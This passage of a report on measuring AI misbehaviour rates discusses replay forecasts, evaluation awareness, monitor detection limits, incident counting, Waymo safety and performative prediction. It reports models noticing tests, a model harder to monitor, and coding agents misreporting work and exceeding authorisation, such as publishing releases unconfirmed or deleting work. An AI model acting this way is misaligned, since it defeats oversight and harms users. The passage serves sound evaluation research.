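Rates also varied while the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each earlier deployment and found that the typical variation within a deployment was greater than the typical change from one model to the next. A new model made more difference than the passage of time only for the behaviours with the biggest swings. OpenAI changed the standing instructions to its models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

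The rate that a forecast has to match therefore changes over time. A simulation could reproduce a model's behaviour in January perfectly and still be wrong about March. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but for GPT-5.5 it never completed the fifth step, in which the developer checks the forecast. In April 2026 it published forecasts in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), warning that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. It acknowledged in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that by July it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

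The harassment figures show how large such changes can be. The April forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 in 100,000, and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the next models, was 8.6 in 100,000. But the July simulation did not show a significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the sixfold drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

The July card gives a median error of 1.2 for the improved simulation. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so it leaves out the effect of changed inputs and can't be compared with the earlier 1.5. OpenAI forecast two statistically significant changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad responses about mental health. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in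 ten unchanged categories would show a significant change by chance.

### Whether models notice the replay

Tests can understate a model's failure rate in use if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The problem may grow with training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training.

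Replays should arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, on real conversations, replays and six groups of conventional tests:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of GPT-5.2 labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
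| The model reasons about how someone oversees or scores it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The replays were much closer to real use than most conventional tests were. But the conventional tests were easy to spot because they included mathematics competition problems and requests to produce a file called solution.py, and the second copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on such cues. It also labelled about 5% of conversations from real use as tests, largely because people try out the model or ask for help with schoolwork.

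Similar percentages do not prove that a model can't tell a replay from a real conversation. It might flag 5% of replays and 5% of real conversations when it sees them separately, yet still pick out the replay when it sees the two side by side. The researchers ran a side-by-side test only for coding agents.

In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked whether the situations that make a model suspicious are also the ones that matter most for safety. If a model becomes suspicious mainly when it has a chance to do serious damage, its average suspicion over ordinary chats will reveal little. Someone suggested in reply that models often become suspicious when tools return errors or files change unexpectedly, and that this is why awareness was lower in the replays than in real use.

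The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists main remedies that include making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of training data, and suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Replayed conversations can resemble real use more closely than invented scenarios can.

### New failures and the detection limit

Forecasting a rate requires knowing which behaviour to count, so the third step includes a search for new behaviours. The only evidence so far that this search works comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the four models. Their audit found calculator hacking when they ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so they could have known about the behaviour in advance.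 They call this evidence limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They then audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found none. They derived the 0.003% limit from these assumptions:

- The audit always finds a new kind of misbehaviour if at least 10 examples are in the sample.
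- There are at most 10 new kinds.
- The chance of missing any kind that is more common than the limit should be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% equally among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The limit $\theta$ is therefore the rate at which a sample of $N$ conversations has a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than 10 examples:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} = 0.005$$

When $N$ is large and $\theta$ is small, this chance depends only on the expected number of examples, $N\theta$. It equals 0.5% when the expected number is 20, so

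$$\theta = \frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 0.0029\%$$

or about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. It requires an average of 3 examples because a tester who recognises failures reliably needs to see only one. Requiring ten examples raises the average from 3 to 15.7, and allowing for ten new kinds raises it to 20.

A service with a billion conversations a day could have about 28,000 cases of a new misbehaviour daily and still be within the limit. This limit applies to the search after release. Before release, the researchers had only about 200,000 of GPT-5.2's conversations to replay. Under the same assumptions, that gives a limit of 1 in 10,000.

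If the audit needs 100 examples to recognise a pattern, the limit for 700,000 conversations becomes about 1 in 5,500. OpenAI ran a related test of whether its monitor for coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, could detect kinds of misbehaviour missing from its instructions. It removed the description of one category at a time. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, 95% of the cases that had scored 3 still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. This matters because human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4.

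A monitor with a 40% chance of catching each example would still catch at least one of ten 99.4% of the time if its misses were independent. The more serious danger is a kind of misbehaviour the monitor misses every time because nothing in its instructions resembles it.

For behaviours already on the list, the graders can count much rarer events. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages, the rate at which a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average. The dangerous answers about drug doses in the earlier example occur in about one conversation in a million, so a replay of 200,000 conversations would have an 18% chance of including at least one.

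### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. The developer can rarely restore everything the agent used to its original state. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

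Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this second model writes the response that the tool would probably have given. They gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that the same command can get the same response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that need nothing from outside
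- a database of past commands and responses from other tasks
- access to network services that allows reading but not changing anything

They tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A copy of GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

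When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. But the researchers chose tasks for which they had the complete state of the code, so the result may not hold for tasks that depend more on the outside world. The original record also becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's.

For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used replays of this kind to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on its employees' coding tasks. GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned in several categories, for example by making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor. Both models had a rate of 0.01% for behaviour rated 3, and neither did anything rated 4. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks in which Astra received about half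 as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such comparisons depend on graders that read the model's written reasoning, because a false statement counts as a fabrication only if the model had some indication that it was false. OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders may flag a model less often if its reasoning reveals less about its intentions, even if it misbehaves just as much.

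### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. WildChat's creators collected its conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

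*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations came from models that did not do this. A new behaviour can therefore show up in replays of old conversations if it depends mainly on the model.

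WildChat was much less useful for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of those in their sample contain only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1. That difference could be due to chance, but Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one category, hiding uncertainty, roughly tripled.

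Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations from WildChat with 15 models from four AI companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to classify each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of these models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll think the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour. They also consider an explanation less favourable to both methods, that ordinary faults such as overconfidence largely determine both rankings.

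Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour its own family when it acts as the judge. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this does not rule out a shared bias. Only the other companies can compare the WildChat rates for their models with real ones, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to do so using their own logs.

### Missing traffic and new abilities

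The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history. The main study also excluded Codex and all use through other companies' software. People may choose a temporary chat because they have something to hide. If the excluded traffic made up half of all use and had ten times the failure rate of the included traffic, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the forecast.

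Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method will work when a model gains substantially new abilities. The GPT-5 models resembled each other, and people could mostly use each one as they had used the last. If a new model can work alone for days, people will give it tasks that no past conversation contains. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks match real ones in kind and length.

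Williams and colleagues suggest catching rare failures on familiar inputs by oversampling the conversations most likely to produce them and then reweighting the results, as in importance sampling.

A replay also ends with the new model's reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. Those responses are often informative, because users complain when a model has misled them or done something they didn't ask for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes how reasoning models can use these reactions to find failures that nobody had thought to look for. This method works only once people are using the model.

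## Rates measured in live use and in incident records

After release, a developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves by having a grader label a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did to check its replay forecasts. The developer then doesn't have to guess what people will ask. But the measured rate depends on what the grader counts as misbehavior, how often it makes mistakes, and whether the developer divides by users, conversations or messages.

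### Flagged conversations and harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

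- **Reality distortion potential** is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude.
- **Action distortion potential** is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

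These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. The researchers usually couldn't see a user's real values or what the user did next, so they also looked for signs in the conversation that a distortion had actually happened. For example, a user might say they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million conversations |
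|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs of actual value judgement distortion | None found | – |

Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The figures are too low only if the grader missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. Actual distortions can range from a mistaken belief with few consequences to a ruined relationship, so none of these figures is a rate of injury.

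The researchers give a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion, but this accounts only for sampling error. In a validation test, the screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. If it missed a tenth of the real cases, the corrected rate would be 0.053%, which is above the interval.

Confusion between neighbouring levels could matter more. Over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart. If 1% of conversations were truly moderate and the grader called 5% of those severe, these mistakes alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% the researchers reported.

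The rate also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If more people turned to Claude for personal advice, the overall rate would rise even if Claude stayed the same.

Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, those rated moderate or severe became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, different people began sending feedback, or users came to trust Claude more. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who relied on complaints would miss many of them.

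OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide differ in definition as well as unit. The figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

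The rates for psychosis and suicide count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were probably distressed before they opened it, and a good reply may have helped some of them. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly, and what happened to the people who got bad replies compared with similar people who didn't.

OpenAI reports bad replies in live use only as relative changes. After an update to GPT-5, the rate of replies that didn't meet its standards fell by about 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many bad replies remained. The updated model met the standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI picked those conversations because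 they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the measured rate also depends on how strict the raters were.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

OpenAI compares the search for these conversations to screening for a rare disease. If 1 in 10,000 people has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

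The problem is worse for rarer behaviours. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100,000 conversations. A grader catches 90% of these cases but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a sample of 10 million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 100 | 90 |
| No misbehaviour | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,090 |

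The developer would measure a rate of about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate, and 99% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. The measured rate would also be nearly useless for spotting changes in the true rate. If the next model misbehaved twice as often, the number of flags would rise by less than 1%, to about 10,180. If a small change in how users write led the grader to flag 0.11% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the number of flags would rise by 1,000.

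A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If $r$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of real cases the grader catches and $f$ is its false-positive rate, the measured rate $m$ is

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, the correction works only if the developer knows $f$ very precisely. If the developer thinks $f$ is 0.099% when it is 0.1%, the formula gives an estimate of 2.1 in 100,000, about double the true rate. Measuring $f$ to within 1% (one standard error) would take about 10,000 false alarms, and so about 10 million conversations already known to be harmless.

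Checking the flagged conversations is much easier. If people read all 10,090 and recognise the 90 real cases, the estimate becomes 1 in 111,000, close to the truth. If they read a random 500, they'll find four or five real cases on average, but could easily find only one or as many as nine.

Checking the flagged conversations doesn't reveal the 10 cases the grader missed, which are among almost 10 million others. Someone who reads 10,000 of those at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. Developers can instead measure how many known examples of misbehaviour the grader catches, though this doesn't measure how well it catches new kinds.

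The published rates for conversations are high enough to rule out false positives on this scale. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 0.076% of conversations a severe rating for reality distortion potential, so its false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.076%. But a false-positive rate of 0.038% would make half of the severe ratings wrong. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take a test on about 8,000 conversations that don't deserve the rating, with no false positives. For the estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages suggest psychosis or mania, the same check would take about 60,000 messages.

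### Coding agents in live use

Agents leave more evidence of what went wrong, because their logs record their actions as well as their words. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that programmers had made public, from 1,639 software projects. The study counted an episode as misalignment only if the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

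GPT-5.4 found 29,896 episodes in its first search. The researchers examined 100 of them and found many false alarms. The model had often flagged behavior that it rated as bad but the programmer hadn't complained about, or attributed a problem to the agent when the log didn't show the cause. So the researchers had GPT-5.4 check every episode against the evidence, and it kept 16,118 (53.9%). Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be real.

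The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the programmer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%. An episode could belong to more than one of these groups. Most did no damage to software or other systems:

| Result | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only wasted effort or lost trust | about 14,590 | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 1,361 | 8.44% |
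| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 0.07% |

The remaining 1% either caused no damage or had results that were not in the log. In most of the 11 worst cases, the agent had gone beyond what the programmer explicitly authorised. One agent published a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about 1 in 1,900. Accounting only for chance, and assuming the cases are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 1,000. The cases may not be independent, because after a session with some misalignment, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of misalignment, compared with 34% otherwise.

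Grading errors could also easily have made the number wrong. On a sample of 100 episodes, the grader's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. If it misclassified just 0.5% of the easily reversed cases as hard to reverse, those errors would account for about 7 of the 11.

The logs also come from programmers who chose to publish their work, so they include little private or corporate use. The count excludes mistakes that programmers fixed without complaining to the agent.

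Agents built into a code editor had 0.132 episodes per message from the programmer, while those run from a command line had 0.051. But programmers sent more messages per session to the command-line agents, and the damage these agents did was more likely to reach systems outside the project. Ranking the two kinds of agent by episodes per message could therefore give a different order from ranking them by serious damage per session.

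Programmers prevented some of the damage. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, but in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. Tang and colleagues warn that people can't keep reviewing everything as agents take on longer tasks. The rate of serious damage could then rise even if the agents didn't make mistakes more often.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. This approach may work less well for actions that can't be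 undone.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending an email) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude judged that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible and that 73% had some human involvement. These figures measure exposure rather than misbehaviour. If agents took 1 in 10,000 of their irreversible actions by mistake, for example, there would be 0.8 such mistakes per million tool calls.

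Anthropic could not tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation, and it believes many of the actions that looked riskiest were tests. It also saw each tool call separately, so it couldn't measure harm that builds up over several individually harmless steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, so the figures may be of little use for estimating harm from agents that handle money or medical records.

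### What incident databases count

Outsiders can't see most companies' logs, so they often rely on public incident records. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses involving AI and other algorithms. Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database collected more than 1,200 incidents between its launch in November 2020 and October 2025, including 279 added in 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which has thousands of entries and also covers hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm.

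Entries in the AI Incident Database cover different amounts of harm. Some describe one event, while others follow a news story that combines many. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many striking cases and too few dull ones because it depends on journalists. The database also leaves out harms that don't happen as separate events, such as students gradually learning less because they rely on AI.

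Live monitoring gives an idea of how much the database leaves out. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 100 million conversations a day would include 48,000 with signs of actual reality distortion, and journalists would never report most of them.

Because many of the incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose, Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable a system is. The incidents show that simple systems can cause serious harm, but they can't show how the risk per use varies with capability, because nobody knows how often people used each kind of system.

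*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this problem the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them more, noticing more of the failures or reporting more of those they notice.

The number of reports is roughly

$$\text{reports} = N \times r \times d$$

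where $N$ is the number of uses, $r$ is the rate of harm per use and $d$ is the share of harms that someone notices and reports. Suppose reports rise from 200 to 400. If use tripled while $d$ stayed the same, the rate of harm fell by a third. If use stayed the same and $d$ doubled, the rate didn't change. If use rose by half and $d$ fell by half, the rate rose by a factor of 2.7. The reports alone are consistent with all three.

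Laws that require companies to report incidents should raise $d$ and make it more stable, but they leave $N$ unknown unless companies must also report usage. In the first years of such a law, reports will probably increase even if AI becomes safer.

Some exposures are hard even to define. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the denominator could be the number of files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do harm, and nobody records any of these. Hiring has a clearer unit, the number of individual decisions AI influences, but Santoro notes that nobody collects this number. Employers don't have to disclose it, even though an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications.

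For hospitals, Santoro considers three units: each output of an AI system, each clinical decision that used one, and each patient encounter in which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital records 10 injuries in a year involving AI. It could report any of these rates:

| Denominator | Number in a year | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Decisions that used AI | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
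| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A software supplier would probably prefer the first, since most of those outputs are produced in the background, where no doctor sees them. Decisions are the most useful unit if the hospital wants to know how AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't log which decisions used AI. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. The hospital would have to compare similar patients treated without AI to show that. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group.

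### Self-driving cars

Santoro regards self-driving cars as the one area of AI that largely avoids the denominator problem, because companies can count both crashes and miles. The crash rate of human drivers is also a natural comparison.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in $n$ miles, the rule of three gives

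$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% at the same confidence, it would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

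Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that first distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
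|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures are Waymo's own and are more recent than the peer-reviewed ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier studies by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles, enough to compare separate types of crash, and the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that reduction as 96% and reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

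There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. They had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate.

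Waymo's advantage varies by crash type. Its cars had only 48% fewer rear-end crashes that caused injuries. These made up about half of its injury crashes, and the figures don't show which driver was at fault.

The evidence for serious injuries also looks solid despite the small numbers. Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With 3 events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 7.8 divided by the number of miles, or about 0.03 per million miles, which is still a seventh of the human rate. The count may rise a little because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and may not have obtained all of them.

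Waymo's summary figures don't establish whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. They combine fatal crashes with serious injuries, so they don't show how many of the three crashes were fatal. Even if none were, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If one was fatal, the distance needed to show a rate no higher than the human one would rise from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

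That human rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. A proper test would use the human rate of fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo drives, and the required distance would depend on that rate.

We can't infer from the 95% fall in serious injuries that deaths fell too. That inference would hold if fatal crashes made up the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. But a self-driving car might avoid nearly all the usual crashes and still have a rare fault that kills someone when it occurs. The miles driven so far can't rule out a fault that causes a death less than once in 100 million miles.

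Waymo also changed its cars, software and service areas while it accumulated these miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so Waymo drove well over a third of these miles in the first half of 2026. Littlewood's rule of restarting the count after every change would discard most of the record. That seems too strict for a fleet whose crash rates have stayed low over many updates, but the record is still weak evidence about new conditions such as snow.

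An independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the general finding but shows a smaller difference. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The rate of police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, and was 35% lower in San Francisco.

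The institute calculated crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage data were available, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Santoro's exception therefore applies only to companies that disclose their mileage.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers need to estimate the frequency of harm well because they lose money when premiums are too low and lose customers when premiums are too high. They have useful data on self-driving cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites an analysis of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of new cars that have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

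Even then, an insurer with a short record has to rely partly on other evidence, so actuaries commonly combine a customer's own claims record with a broader benchmark. Under one traditional rule, the record gets full weight after 1,082 claims, when the observed frequency has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. A smaller record of $n$ claims gets a weight of $\sqrt{n/1{,}082}$, so 100 claims would get a weight of about 30%. For a self-driving car, the rest of the estimate can come from human drivers' claims records. A chatbot that gives medical advice has few claims so far and no equally good benchmark.

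Some insurers have tried to reduce their coverage of other AI harms. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. He also cites a legal analysis that found a wave of AI exclusions in policies that protect company directors and officers from lawsuits. The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, has identified AI liability as an emerging risk.

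The contrast with self-driving cars suggests that insurers doubt they can estimate these harms well enough to price them, but there are other explanations. Courts haven't settled who is liable for many AI mistakes. An insurer may also refuse a risk even when it knows the average number of claims, if the claims could all arrive together. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. The average is 100 claims a year in either case. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive between 80 and 120 in most years. If they all come from one flaw in the model, it will receive none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other.

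## How users' and attackers' choices change the frequency

A rate of harm measured in past use predicts future harm only if people keep using the system in much the same way. A new model can change how people use it, and so change the distribution of inputs. For example, more people will ask about their symptoms if the model gives better medical advice, and more fraudsters will use it if it writes more convincing phishing emails.

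### Feedback between a model and its inputs

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback in general, and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. The prediction affects a patient's treatment and habits, which change the chance of disease.

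Perdomo and colleagues describe the feedback with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and gives the distribution of data that will exist once people use the model. They show that the map covers people changing what they submit to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who open new accounts to raise their credit scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, extends the idea to attacks on models, since attackers also change their inputs to get a different result.

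In the sum for expected harms, both the number of uses and the input distribution then depend on the model. Let $n(x)$ be the number of times people send input $x$ to the old model, and $e(x)$ the old model's elicitation probability. If $n'(x)$ and $e'(x)$ are the same quantities for the new model, the number of dangerous answers changes by

$$\sum_x n(x)\,[e'(x)-e(x)] \;+\; \sum_x [n'(x)-n(x)]\,e'(x)$$

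The left sum is the effect of the new model on the old inputs, which a developer can estimate before release by replaying past conversations. The right sum is the effect of people's reactions to the new model, which happen only after release.

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests a day for help with a certain scam and complies with 1% of them, or 10 a day. A new model complies with 5%, so replaying the same requests on it predicts 50 successes a day. But scammers learn that the new model complies more often, and requests rise to 4,000 a day, which makes 200 successes. The replay predicted an increase of 40 successes a day, but the actual increase was 190.

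The theory doesn't provide the distribution map. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* points out that the forecaster doesn't know it, and that outcomes can move away from whatever the forecaster publishes. The paper also assumes that people's reactions change only the outcomes, not the inputs, so its results don't apply directly to an assistant whose users start asking new questions.

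Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining it on that data would change nothing. They found that repeated retraining leads to such a model when, broadly, people do not react too strongly to each change in the model.

The frequency of harm can level off or keep growing, depending on how often attacks succeed. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day regardless of the results, and each success leads to 5 more attempts the next day. If 10% of attempts succeed, attempts level off at 200 a day, with 20 successes. If 15% succeed, they level off at 400 a day, with 60 successes, so raising the success rate by half triples the harm. If 20% succeed, each day brings 100 more attempts than the last, until something else stops the growth.

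### How quickly use changes

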